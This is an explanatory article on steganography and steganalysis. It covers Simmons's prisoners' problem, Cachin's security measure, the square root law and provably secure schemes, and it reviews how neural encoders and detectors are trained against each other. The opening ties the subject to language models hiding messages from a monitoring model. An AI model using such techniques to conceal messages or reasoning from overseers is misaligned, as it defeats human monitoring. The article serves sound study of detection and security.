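# Training hidden-message encoders against detectors that learn: who wins

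## The sender, the receiver and the watcher

Steganography means hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a page of text, so that an onlooker has no reason to suspect it is there. Steganalysis means detecting such messages. Steganography is an ancient craft. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells Herodotus's story of how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' hostile plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet. Digital steganography was for decades a contest between human designers, in which one researcher found a way to hide bits in an image and another found a statistical test to detect them.

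Since 2016 researchers have also trained pairs of neural networks against each other, one to hide messages and the other to detect them. More recently they have studied language models (systems that generate text) that earn rewards in training while a second model, the monitor, checks what they write. Such training can produce ways of hiding messages that no designer had in mind, but researchers can also retrain a detector on the new encoder's output. They want to know which side improves faster, and the answer depends a good deal on what each side knows and on what counts as winning.

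### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, presented the standard setting in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter goes through the warden. If he finds a plan, or anything scrambled that might be one, he puts both in solitary confinement. So they have to write letters that look harmless but still carry the plan.

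The prison story came from a problem about nuclear treaties. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The scheme's messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge. If those signatures had room for a few extra bits, the bits could reveal which silos held missiles.

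*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives a one-bit example of such a leak. The sender secretly holds two encryption keys, and a message encrypted under either one decrypts to the same text. An inspector decrypts it, finds the text he expected and lets it through. The receiver, who knows both keys, also works out which one the sender used. The first key means 0 and the second means 1, so the receiver gets a bit that the inspector misses.

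The same method works in images and in prose. Whenever a sender can choose between equally acceptable options, such as two adjacent shades of grey or the words "big" and "large", the choice can carry information.

An image or text with no hidden message is a *cover*, and one with a hidden message is a *stego object*. The prisoners and the warden become three algorithms. In *Steganography using a 3-player game* (Yedroudj, Comby and Chaumont, 2019), all three are neural networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) uses the same three roles for text.

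| In the prison | Term | Usual name in papers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner who writes | Encoder | Alice | Puts the message in and outputs a stego object |
| Prisoner who reads | Receiver | Bob | Recovers the message from the stego object |
| Warden | Detector | Eve | Classifies an object as cover or stego |

A warden can also alter messages. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which provoked the reply "is father dead or deceased?" Wardens who alter messages are called active, and those who only inspect them are called passive. The detector in the table is passive because it only outputs a verdict.

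### Hiding a message and encrypting it

Encryption hides the content of a message, while steganography hides its existence. The difference matters whenever exchanging secret messages is incriminating even if nobody else can read them. Anderson and Petitcolas give the example of a soldier who exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government.

In practice a sender encrypts the message first and then hides the result, which is the order Yedroudj and colleagues assume. Encrypting first also helps the hiding, because properly encrypted bits look like fair coin flips and add no pattern of their own to the cover. The hiding still fails if a detector can reliably tell stego objects from covers, even if it can't decrypt the message.

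### Keys and payload

*Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (Böhme, 2010) describes a hiding system as a pair of functions. The embedding function takes a message, a cover and a secret key, and returns a stego object. The extraction function takes the stego object and the same key, and returns the message, so the receiver doesn't need the original cover. The two parties must have agreed on the key beforehand.

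The 2026 survey's definition for text differs only in the embedding function's inputs, which are the key, the message and the history of the channel. The function takes no finished cover because the algorithm can write the innocent-looking text itself.

In the simplest image method, the encoder overwrites the last binary digit of selected pixels with message bits, and the key determines which pixels it uses. Each pixel in an eight-bit greyscale image has a brightness between 0 and 255, so overwriting the last digit changes it by at most one step. The eye may not notice the change, but Anderson and Petitcolas call plain overwriting trivial for an alert third party to detect.

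*Payload* is the number of hidden bits per unit of cover. For plain images the unit is the pixel, and for text it may be the word. For JPEG files, which store an image as a set of frequency coefficients, researchers usually count bits per non-zero coefficient. At 0.4 bits per pixel, an image of 256 by 256 pixels holds about 26,000 hidden bits, or a little over three kilobytes. Longer messages require more changes to the cover, which makes them easier to detect, so a claim that an encoder is hard to detect means little without the payload.

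### Scoring a detector

A detector can go wrong in two ways. It can flag a cover as stego, which is a *false alarm*, or pass a stego object as a cover, which is a *miss*. The usual summary score, *detection error* or P_e, is the average of the two rates:

P_e = (false-alarm rate + miss rate) / 2

Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, tested a 20-layer network against J-UNIWARD, a hand-designed method for hiding data in JPEG images, at 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient. In a test on 100,000 covers and their 100,000 stego counterparts, the network raised false alarms on 17.5% of covers and missed 18.7% of stego images, for an average error rate (P_e) of 18.1%.

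A perfect detector has a P_e of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. Scores well above 50% also occur, and are a sign that the encoder has changed in a way the detector's training did not cover. Anyone who knew about such a score could reverse the detector's verdicts and do better than chance.

P_e gives covers and stego objects equal weight, which is useful for comparing methods but misleading as a forecast of detection in practice. Suppose one image in a thousand carries a message. Among a million images, the detector above would catch about 813 of the 1,000 stego images but also flag about 175,000 covers, so fewer than one flagged image in 200 would contain a message. An encoder that seems to perform badly at a P_e of 18% might still be fairly safe if its images are mixed with enough covers.

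### What a detector's gradient gives away

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, the weights. Chaumont (2019), in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018*, describes how a detector of this sort learns: researchers supply images with the labels "cover" and "stego", and the network's weights change in response to its errors. A formula called the loss measures the error. If the network gives a stego image a probability F of being stego, a common choice of loss is −log F (natural logarithm), which comes to about 0.11 when F is 0.9 and 2.30 when F is 0.1. The gradient states, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

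new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

It repeats this over many thousands of images.

The detector's score depends on the pixels as well as the weights, so the calculation that gives a gradient for each weight can also give one for each pixel. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (Shi, Tondi and colleagues, 2019) describes using the gradient to improve the detector, with the image fixed, or to fool it, with the weights fixed. To fool the detector, the gradient is computed with the false label "cover" on a stego image, and it shows which way to nudge each pixel.

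An encoder cannot follow those directions everywhere, because its changes also have to encode the message. Where the method could raise or lower a value by one, Tang and colleagues' encoder favours the change that pushes the score towards "cover", and the receiver can still extract the message in the usual way. If the encoder is itself a neural network, the gradient can pass through the image into the encoder's weights. This makes co-training possible, with the encoder and detector taking turns to update against each other's current version.

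All this information, though, concerns one detector with one set of weights. A change that fools it may be plain to another.

### Three meanings of "the encoder wins"

The encoder's weakest win is over a *stale detector*, one whose training ended before the encoder's latest change. Tang and colleagues call a person who relies on such a detector adversary-unaware. In their set-up, the encoder has access to the detector's gradients, while the detector has not been trained on the new stego images, so the encoder's win is not very surprising. It still matters wherever people install a detector and never retrain it.

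A win over a *fresh detector* is harder. The experimenter freezes the encoder, runs it on many covers, trains a detector on the results and then tests that detector on new images. A P_e of 50% is a complete win at that payload, and a P_e a few points above an older method's is an improvement. A small network with little training data may fail where a larger one would succeed, so a high P_e is evidence only about the detectors tested.

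The strongest claim is that no detector, including ones nobody has built, can distinguish covers from stego objects. Experiments cannot establish this because they test only a finite number of detectors. Proving it requires a mathematical argument, and theory sets limits on what any detector can do. Refuting the claim is much easier. Böhme considers a hiding system broken once a detector does better than random guessing. By that standard, a P_e of 45% that holds up on enough images shows that a system is broken, and few practical methods would pass.

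Much of the disagreement over whether encoders or detectors are ahead comes from switching between these claims. An encoder can push an outdated detector's error above 50% and clearly lose to a newly trained one a day later, and both results are correct.

### Why the watcher knows the method

A new detector needs training examples, and its builder can produce them only by knowing how the encoder works. Researchers routinely assume that the builder knows this. They follow a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for cryptography in 1883, which is to assume that the opponent knows the method and let security rest on the key alone. Correspondents can replace a key quickly, but a method is slow to replace, and an opponent can study it in software and publications.

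According to *Steganography Security* (2018), the key in cryptography determines whether an outsider can read the content, while in steganography it should determine whether an outsider can detect the communication at all. A watcher who knows the method but not the key can hide his own messages in his own covers, using keys he makes up, and train a detector on the results. If that detector also works on the prisoners' letters, their key was not protecting them from detection.

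The assumption also allows fair comparisons. Yedroudj and colleagues call such a watcher "clairvoyant" and consider the assumption useful for comparing embedding algorithms. A poor method can score well against an ignorant watcher merely because it is new.

The assumption is still generous to the watcher, because real watchers often don't know which method a sender uses or where the covers come from. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* acknowledges that most published results, including its authors' own, apply "in laboratory conditions". The cryptographic rule also doesn't settle everything a watcher might know. Böhme points out that a sender can choose which cover to use, a freedom with no direct counterpart in encryption. Shi and colleagues study a watcher who knows the embedding algorithm but has to guess one of its settings.

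With learned encoders, it is also unclear which parts belong to the method and which to the key. Two early systems used the networks' weights and the training images as the shared secret. Yedroudj and colleagues object that this amounts to hiding every message under the same key, which makes detection very easy. Their encoder takes a separate key that determines where in the image each message bit goes, and the sender can change this key for every image without retraining the network.

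## What theory had settled before neural networks

A watcher who knows the encoding method can make any number of training examples. But if the encoder's output had exactly the same statistics as ordinary covers, even an ideal detector could only guess. Practical encoders don't match those statistics exactly, and theorists wanted to know how large the difference can be before the sender gets caught.

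### Measuring the leak

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed the standard measure in 1998. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an ordinary source of covers produces a particular object x, and P_S(x) the probability that the encoder sends it. The *relative entropy* of the two distributions, also known as the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, is

D = Σ P_C(x) × ln( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible object. Natural logarithms give an answer in nats. D is zero only if the two distributions match exactly, and Cachin called a system of that kind perfectly secure. The definition applies equally to text, where Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, use it to compare generated sentences with natural ones.

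Suppose that 52% of the pixels in some source of covers have 0 as their last binary digit. An encoder that overwrites those digits with encrypted message bits will produce 0 only half the time. For one pixel, the leak is

0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats

If the pixels are independent of one another, their leaks add up, so 12 or 13 overwritten pixels leak about 0.01 nats between them.

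### From a leak to a detection error

Whatever a detector does inside, it ends up sorting all possible objects into two piles, those it flags and those it passes. Covers land in the flagged pile with probability α, the false-alarm rate. Stego objects land there with probability 1 − β, where β is the miss rate. The difference between these two probabilities can't exceed the *total variation distance* T, which is the largest difference that any way of sorting could produce. So 1 − β − α is at most T, and since P_e is the average of α and β,

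P_e ≥ (1 − T) / 2

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, caps T at √(D/2). Putting the two together gives

P_e ≥ ½ × (1 − √(D/2))

With a leak of 0.01 nats, √(D/2) is about 0.07, and P_e cannot fall below 46%. That holds for every possible detector.

However, the guarantee covers only a single object. If a watcher collects 100 independent objects from the same sender, each leaking 0.01 nats, the total leak is 1 nat. √(D/2) is then about 0.71, and the lower bound on P_e drops to about 15%. At 200 objects, the bound reaches zero.

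Even the best possible detector may do worse than the bound permits. In one case simple enough to solve exactly, each object is reduced to a single measurement with a bell-curve distribution, and a hidden message shifts the average by 0.14 standard deviations. That shift leaks 0.01 nats.

| Objects pooled | Total leak (nats) | Floor under P_e | P_e of the best detector, bell-curve case |
|---|---|---|---|
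| 1 | 0.01 | 46% | 47% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 32% | 36% |
| 100 | 1 | 15% | 24% |
| 200 | 2 | 0% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% |

The same D also limits a watcher who must avoid false alarms, for example because stego images are rare. Reducing an object to a verdict can't add information, so the relative entropy between the verdicts on covers and the verdicts on stego objects is at most D. A detector that never flags a cover therefore has a miss rate of at least e^(−D). It misses at least 99% of stego objects when it tests them one at a time, and in the pooled test it misses at least 37% of senders who leak 1 nat in total.

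Pooling is one reason a figure in nats per object is incomplete by itself. In *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, Song, Kong and You list among the limitations of Cachin's definition that security depends greatly on the number of samples and on the number of values each sample can take.

### The square root law

A sender can shrink the leak by hiding less. In the example of the last digits, suppose the encoder overwrites only a fraction r of the pixels. The gap between covers and stego objects shrinks from 2 percentage points to 2r points. For small gaps, relative entropy grows with the square of the gap, so the leak per pixel is now about 0.0008 × r². Over n pixels the encoder hides m = r × n bits, and the total leak comes to

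0.0008 × r² × n = 0.0008 × m² / n

To hold this at 0.01 nats, m has to stay at about 3.5 × √n. An image of 256 by 256 pixels could then carry about 900 bits, compared with the 26,000 it holds at 0.4 bits per pixel. An image with four times as many pixels could carry about 1,800 bits, or half as many per pixel. The square root matters more than the exact numbers, because the 52% figure is invented and the traces in real images are subtler.

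Andrew Ker proved a result of this form in 2007 for messages spread over batches of covers. Tomáš Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich extended it in 2009 to covers in which each element depends on the one before it. Under this *square root law*, if the payload grows faster than √n, some detector's error falls towards zero as n increases. If it grows more slowly, every detector's error rises towards 50%.

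The law applies only to imperfect encoders, because one with D = 0 leaks nothing and can hide a fixed number of bits per pixel indefinitely. It also requires that the encoder make its changes independently of one another and that their number grow in proportion to the payload. If the positions of the changes also carry information, the safe payload rises to the order of √n × log n. The proof also assumes the watcher knows exactly how covers are distributed, which real watchers have to estimate.

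Under those conditions, a longer correspondence favors the watcher. A sender with 100 images of 256 by 256 pixels can safely hide about 9,000 bits in total, or 90 per image. If the sender keeps hiding 900 bits per image, the total leak reaches 1 nat by the hundredth image, and the watcher only has to keep the files to accumulate that evidence. A sender who doesn't know how long the correspondence will last can't work out a safe rate in advance.

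Collecting more images over time helps the watcher only if the watcher can tell which ones come from the same person. The sender can choose how to divide a message among those images. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier game about this choice, in which one player spreads a message over several similar covers and the other tests whether the set contains any message.

### Watchers with limited computing time

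Cachin's measure assumes a watcher with unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn instead assumed a watcher who has to finish in a reasonable time, and got a much more positive result.

They define security through a game. The warden can draw as many letters as he likes from the prisoner's usual correspondence. He then queries a black box that either hides messages of his choosing in letters or ignores them and returns ordinary letters, and he has to say which it does. His *advantage* is the difference between the probabilities that he answers "stego" in the two cases. If he flags stego more often than covers, his P_e is (1 − advantage)/2. A warden is efficient if his running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The system is secure if, as the key gets longer, every efficient warden's advantage shrinks faster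 than one over any power of the key length.

The fuller 2009 version of Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's *Provably Secure Steganography* gives a simple method for sending one hidden bit. Alice and Bob share a key and a counter. A keyed function turns the counter and any letter into a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. To send a 1, Alice drafts a letter she might have sent anyway and computes its value. If the value is 1, she sends the letter. Otherwise, she drafts a second letter and sends that one whatever its value. Bob computes the value of the letter he receives. As long as the two drafts differ, he gets the intended bit three times out of four, so Alice repeats each bit over many letters and Bob takes the majority.

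If the keyed function were truly random, this scheme would leave no trace. Alice would normally write a given letter d with probability P(d). Under the scheme, she sends d either because it is her first draft and it matches (probability ½ × P(d)), or because her first draft fails to match and d is her second (again ½ × P(d)). The sum is P(d), the same as if she were hiding nothing. So a warden who can tell the difference must be detecting that the keyed function isn't truly random, and anyone could use his method to attack the function itself with the same advantage.

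The proof requires Alice to have a *sampler*, a source of covers that can produce alternative next letters, each with the right probability given everything she has sent so far. Hopper and colleagues prove that every secure encoder requires one, since a secure encoder is itself a way of drawing ordinary letters. They also call the sampler the weakest point of their constructions. If the sampler is a person, their second draft of a letter probably depends on the first, and a real warden could exploit that.

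Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Their faster method hides several bits at once by drafting until a whole block of letters has the right value. This takes about 2^b drafts for b bits, or about a thousand drafts for 10 bits and a million for 20. They prove that no method that only draws samples and must work for every kind of cover can do substantially better.

An encoder that knows the probabilities can avoid this penalty. Language models calculate a probability for every possible next word, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* lists several methods that leave those probabilities unchanged, so that D = 0 relative to the model's ordinary output. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's output also differs from natural text, and a watcher who expects human writing can look for that difference.

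### The assumption underneath

A suitable keyed function exists if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) do. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers rely on candidates that have survived attack so far, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022). A practical proof that P = NP (that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) would break every candidate, but that question is still open in December 2026, as Knodel notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026).

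In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* explains as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Disproving it would not by itself overturn the steganographic theorem, which relies on a weaker assumption. The theorem fails only if an efficient algorithm can reverse every candidate function, and an algorithm can be much faster than exhaustive search without being efficient.

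Other results concern particular candidates. A sender might well use the cipher AES as the keyed function. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sped up an attack on a simplified version of AES-128 with seven of the usual ten rounds. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for solving some problems on lattices, the repeating grids of points that several newer encryption schemes are based on. According to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, the algorithm needs more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the same article, the cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai says that nothing has changed for real-world security but urges colleagues to think hard about their assumptions. The public record may be incomplete, since thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs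 in Cryptography* attributes the official warnings of early December to further findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published.

The assumption that one-way functions exist still stands, though there is less confidence in some of the candidate functions. Even if it proved false, secure steganography might still be possible. Hopper and colleagues argued in 2009 that secure hiding requires one-way functions, but Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, showed that it doesn't necessarily. A watcher can also attack the sampler more easily than the cryptography, because even a slight error in the sampler can reveal that a message is hidden.

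### When the watcher anticipates the encoder

Most designers of image methods had no sampler. They started from one photograph and tried to change it where the changes would be least conspicuous, usually in textured areas such as foliage, where a detector has trouble predicting pixel values. Researchers call this *adaptive* embedding. Yedroudj and colleagues describe the usual version as "naive" because the designer doesn't consider how the watcher will respond. A watcher who can work out which areas the designer would choose will look for messages there.

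Pascal Schöttle and Rainer Böhme modelled this as a game in which the encoder chooses where to hide the message, the detector chooses where to look, and each accounts for the other's strategy. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, adaptive embedding can be less secure in this game than choosing places at random.

In a hypothetical example, an image has one smooth spot and one textured spot. The encoder changes one of them, and the watcher can examine only one. If he examines the changed spot, he detects the change 90% of the time if the spot is smooth and 60% of the time if it is textured. If he examines the other spot, he detects nothing. For simplicity, the example leaves out false alarms.

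| Encoder's rule | Caught if the watcher examines the smooth spot | Caught if he examines the textured spot |
|---|---|---|
| Always textured | 0% | 60% |
| Either spot, half the time each | 45% | 30% |
| Smooth 40%, textured 60% | 36% | 36% |

The adaptive rule works perfectly against a watcher who only examines the smooth spot, but a watcher who has understood the rule catches the encoder 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a coin toss. Under the last rule, the watcher does equally well wherever he looks. If he examines the smooth spot 40% of the time, the encoder can't improve either. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. The encoder still prefers texture, but it sometimes uses a pixel that a naive method would never touch.

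Schöttle and Böhme found the equilibrium for a simple case, and later work extended the model to covers whose statistics follow a bell curve. Yedroudj and colleagues find the idea attractive but say the mathematics often requires unrealistic assumptions. They propose simulating the game instead. Alice has both sides compete on her own computer until they settle, then uses the resulting encoder.

Two algorithms, MOD in 2011 and ASO in 2012, had already adapted an encoder to a detector that learns, without deep networks. Each keeps a map of embedding costs, which rates how risky it would be to change each pixel, and the encoder hides the message at the lowest total cost it can. The algorithm uses a detector, which Yedroudj and colleagues call an oracle, to adjust the costs so that the stego images are harder for it to recognise. It then updates the oracle and repeats both steps until it meets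 a stopping criterion. The algorithm is not guaranteed to stop at an equilibrium, and any equilibrium it reaches applies only to the kind of detector used in the loop. Another kind may still detect the changes easily. Shi and colleagues later measured an equilibrium between an encoder and a neural detector directly, over a single setting.

### Who runs out first

The theorems are most definite when one side already knows how covers behave, but in practice both sides have to learn this from examples. The square root law assumes the watcher knows the exact statistics of covers, and it shows that an imperfect encoder that keeps sending at a steady rate is eventually detected. Hopper and colleagues instead assume the encoder has a perfect sampler of covers, and they show that no efficient watcher can then detect the hidden messages.

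The last-digit example gives an idea of how much data that takes. To reproduce the 52% share of zeros, an encoder must first estimate it. With N independent sample pixels, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.5/√N, which leaves an average leak of 1/(2N) nats for every pixel sent. Keeping the total leak below 0.01 nats takes 50 sample pixels for each pixel sent, or about 50 images studied for every image used. This is for a single number. With k separate numbers to learn, the average leak is k times as large, and a realistic description of photographs or prose needs a great many.

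The watcher has the same difficulty. If the encoder overwrites a tenth of the pixels, the share of last digits that are zero falls by 0.2 percentage points. An estimate of the normal share from 62,500 pixels is typically off by about that much, so the watcher needs several times as many pixels to distinguish the drop from sampling error. He also has to know, or discover, that he should count last digits.

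Better data and larger models help both sides, and none of these results determines which side improves faster. That depends on how many covers each side can study, which patterns its model can represent, and how quickly it can retrain after the other changes.

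## Three networks trained together, 2016 to 2018

In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2016), Abadi and Andersen of Google Brain trained three neural networks together as a sender (Alice), a receiver (Bob) and an eavesdropper (Eve). Their experiment concerned encryption, so the output did not have to look innocent. Alice took a 16-bit message and a fresh 16-bit key and produced 16 numbers. Bob tried to reconstruct the message from the numbers and the key, and Eve from the numbers alone.

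Eve's loss is the number of bits it gets wrong. Alice and Bob share a loss, which is Bob's number of wrong bits plus a penalty:

penalty = ((8 − Eve's wrong bits) / 8)²

The penalty is zero when Eve gets 8 of the 16 bits wrong, the average for random guessing. A higher target would backfire, like a P_e above 50%, because Eve could reverse its answers and get more than half the bits right.

Training alternates between one batch of examples for Alice and Bob and two for Eve, which gives Eve a slight advantage. In one successful run, Bob learned to reconstruct the messages, and Eve slowly began to reconstruct them too. Around step 10,000 the code changed in a way that Eve could not adapt to, and by step 15,000 Eve's accuracy was close to chance.

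Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and retrained Eve from random weights five times, for up to 250,000 steps each time. Six of their 20 runs had already failed, either because Bob made too many errors or because Eve made too few. In the other 14, the original Eve got more than 7.3 bits wrong. The best of the five retrained Eves in each run got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1, so all 14 codes leaked more to a new eavesdropper than to the one they had been trained against. Abadi and Andersen set a pass mark of six wrong bits, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and 10 of the 20 runs met it.

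Abadi and Andersen also tried a version with a public key, which Eve could see. In most runs, a retrained Eve read the messages nearly as well as Bob. One run withstood all five retrainings, but they suspect that its code was merely obscure.

### Why the ideal detector ends up guessing

This kind of training builds on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A generator G turns random noise z into images, and a discriminator D gives each image x a probability D(x) of being real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

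V = average of ln D(x) over real images + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it, which makes this a *minimax* game.

If the generator stays fixed, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Suppose an image x has probability p_real(x) among real images and p_gen(x) among generated ones. It contributes p_real(x) × ln D(x) + p_gen(x) × ln(1 − D(x)) to V, and that sum is largest when

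D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

An image that is three times as common among real images as among generated ones should therefore get a score of 0.75. With this discriminator, V equals −ln 4 plus twice the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which measures how far the two distributions lie from their average and is zero only if they are identical. The generator minimizes V by matching the real distribution exactly. Every image then scores ½, and V is −ln 4, about −1.39.

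In steganography, covers take the place of real images, and stego objects take the place of generated ones. Ideally, the game ends in perfect security in Cachin's sense, where even the best possible detector can only guess.

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that training reaches the ideal result assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator is fully optimized after every change to the generator. In their experiments, they updated the discriminator once for each generator update, because training it fully each time would have taken far too much computation.

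### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a win for the generator means when the discriminator has a limited number of weights. A generator that only reproduces pictures from a fixed random sample of real photographs is very different from the real source, which keeps producing new ones. But a discriminator with p weights can't separate the two by more than a small margin ε if the sample holds somewhat more than p/ε² pictures. For a million weights and a margin of 0.1, that is about 100 million pictures, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

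The proof relies on the fact that a network with p weights can carry out only a limited number of substantially different tests. On any one test, the average score over a big enough album is close to the average over the whole source, and an album of the stated size is big enough for this to hold on all the tests at once. More training images don't help the discriminator, because it is limited by its number of weights.

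An encoder that defeats every detector of one size may therefore still lose easily to a larger one. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that training will lead to it, although Arora and colleagues mention a follow-up experiment that did find too little variety in the output of trained generators. They also prove that a large enough mixture of generators can keep every discriminator of a given size from doing much better than guessing, though ordinary training may not find that mixture.

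A bigger discriminator also has a drawback. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that a rich enough family of discriminators can detect any difference between two distributions, but that a small family guarantees that results on the training images carry over to new ones. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) cites later cases in which a limited discriminator approximates the true distance between distributions, provided that some generator can reproduce the real distribution exactly. An encoder that must fit a message into an existing photograph may not meet that condition.

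### Hayes and Danezis: the game with images

*Generating steganographic images via adversarial training* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) adapted the three-network setup from encryption to hiding messages in images. Its encoder takes a 32 by 32 pixel image and 100 to 400 random bits, a payload of about 0.1 to 0.4 bits per pixel. The encoder's first layer connects every pixel and every message bit to every unit of the next layer, so training can determine which part of the image carries which bit. The detector has a similar design to the receiver but outputs a single number, the probability that an image is a cover.

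Each network has its own loss. With C for the cover, C′ for the stego image, M for the message and M′ for the receiver's version of it, they are:

receiver's loss = distance between M and M′

detector's loss = −ln(probability it gives to the correct label)

encoder's loss = λ_A × distance between C and C′ + λ_B × receiver's loss + λ_E × detector's loss on C′

The last term is meant to bring the detector's output to ½. As printed, the formula would reward the encoder for being detected, so in practice the sign or the label is presumably reversed. The terms also conflict, because an encoder that returns the cover unchanged is impossible to detect but sends no message. Hayes and Danezis chose the three weights λ by trying many combinations.

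Hayes and Danezis trained the networks on batches of 32 images, using each batch to update either the encoder and receiver or the detector. On CelebA, a set of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, the encoder began to hide messages successfully after about 30 steps. After 150 steps, the receiver recovered nearly every bit at 0.1 and 0.4 bits per pixel. Above 0.4, picture quality dropped and they could no longer find a workable balance between the losses.

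The detector's loss stayed at about 0.69 on both covers and stego images. A detector that gives every image a 50% chance of containing a message has a loss of −ln ½, or 0.693. The two losses add up to about 1.39, which is ln 4, the value for the ideal game, so by this measure the encoder had won completely.

Hayes and Danezis point out that fooling the co-trained detector is easy by design, and they also tested their method against fresh detectors. They trained an encoder on 5,000 images and compared it with HUGO, WOW and S-UNIWARD, three adaptive methods designed by human experts. For each method they trained two detectors from scratch on 5,000 covers and 5,000 stego images, then tested them on the same number of new images of each kind. One detector was ATS, an existing design based on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The other was a new copy of their own detector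 network, Eve. They ran the tests on CelebA and on BOSS, a standard collection of 10,000 greyscale photographs of varied scenes.

| Accuracy at 0.4 bits per pixel | BOSS, ATS | BOSS, fresh Eve | CelebA, ATS | CelebA, fresh Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder (Alice) | 83% | 79% | 95% | 90% |
| HUGO | 66% | 59% | 94% | 89% |
| WOW | 75% | 74% | 89% | 85% |
| S-UNIWARD | 77% | 72% | 91% | 84% |

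Half the test images were covers, so P_e is 100% minus the accuracy. For the learned encoder, P_e was 17% to 21% on BOSS and 5% to 10% on CelebA, far below the 50% that co-training had suggested.

The learned encoder was the easiest to detect in all four columns. Hayes and Danezis conclude that it does not perform significantly worse than the experts' methods. That conclusion is reasonable for CelebA, where the encoder trailed HUGO by one percentage point, but on BOSS its P_e was half of HUGO's. The images were also very small, and by the square root law the same payload per pixel would be easier to detect in larger ones.

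The fresh Eve had the same design as the co-trained one, so Arora and colleagues' limit on small discriminators doesn't explain the gap between the two tests. A network of that size could tell the images apart, but co-training had not produced the weights to do it. Training was short, and the encoder kept changing while the detector learned.

A second team got much the same result. In *Synchronized Detection and Recovery of Steganographic Messages with Adversarial Learning*, Shi and Zhang (2018) trained a similar set of three networks on 64-by-64-pixel images. Separately trained detectors recognised the output with 92% to 94% accuracy on CelebA and 82% to 83% on BossBase, a version of BOSS. Accuracy against HUGO was lower, at 91% to 93% on CelebA and 68% to 72% on BossBase, although Shi and Zhang write that their generated images are harder to detect.

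Chaumont also criticises the engineering in Hayes and Danezis's system. For instance, the encoder outputs arbitrary decimals, but ordinary image files store whole numbers, and rounding could damage the message. He also faults the tests for not using the best detectors of the day. Later retests of such encoders did more to address this problem.

### Detectors that trained on the wrong images

In *HiDDeN* (2018), Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues also train an encoder, a receiver and a detector together, but they use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The encoder receives a copy of the whole message at every pixel position, so it can place any bit anywhere. A layer between the encoder and the receiver can crop, blur or compress the image during training, so that the two networks learn to send messages that survive these changes. Training with simulated JPEG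 compression raised the share of bits that the receiver read correctly after real JPEG compression from 50%, which is chance, to 85%.

HiDDeN's detector is smaller than its receiver, with three blocks of filters instead of eight. Zhu and colleagues show that training with the detector improves the look of the images, which had visible blemishes without it. They do not report whether it made the messages harder for other detectors to find.

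Zhu and colleagues tested detection by hiding about 0.2 bits per pixel in BOSS images of 512 by 512 pixels. The detector ATS produces its own training examples by running the hiding method again on the images under examination. When ATS could use the actual encoder, it classified 98% of images correctly, compared with 70% when the hiding method was HUGO and 68% when it was WOW or S-UNIWARD. Zhu and colleagues then trained five more encoders with the same design and data but different random starting weights. When ATS learned from those five and was tested on a sixth, its accuracy fell to 50%.

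Zhu and colleagues describe the sixth encoder as undetectable by a watcher who doesn't have its weights, but ATS had not been trained on that encoder's output. The result shows that encoders from different training runs leave different traces, so a sender can make an existing detector outdated by retraining the encoder from a new random start. The figure for an up-to-date detector is 98%, which is much worse for the encoder than the experts' 68% to 70%.

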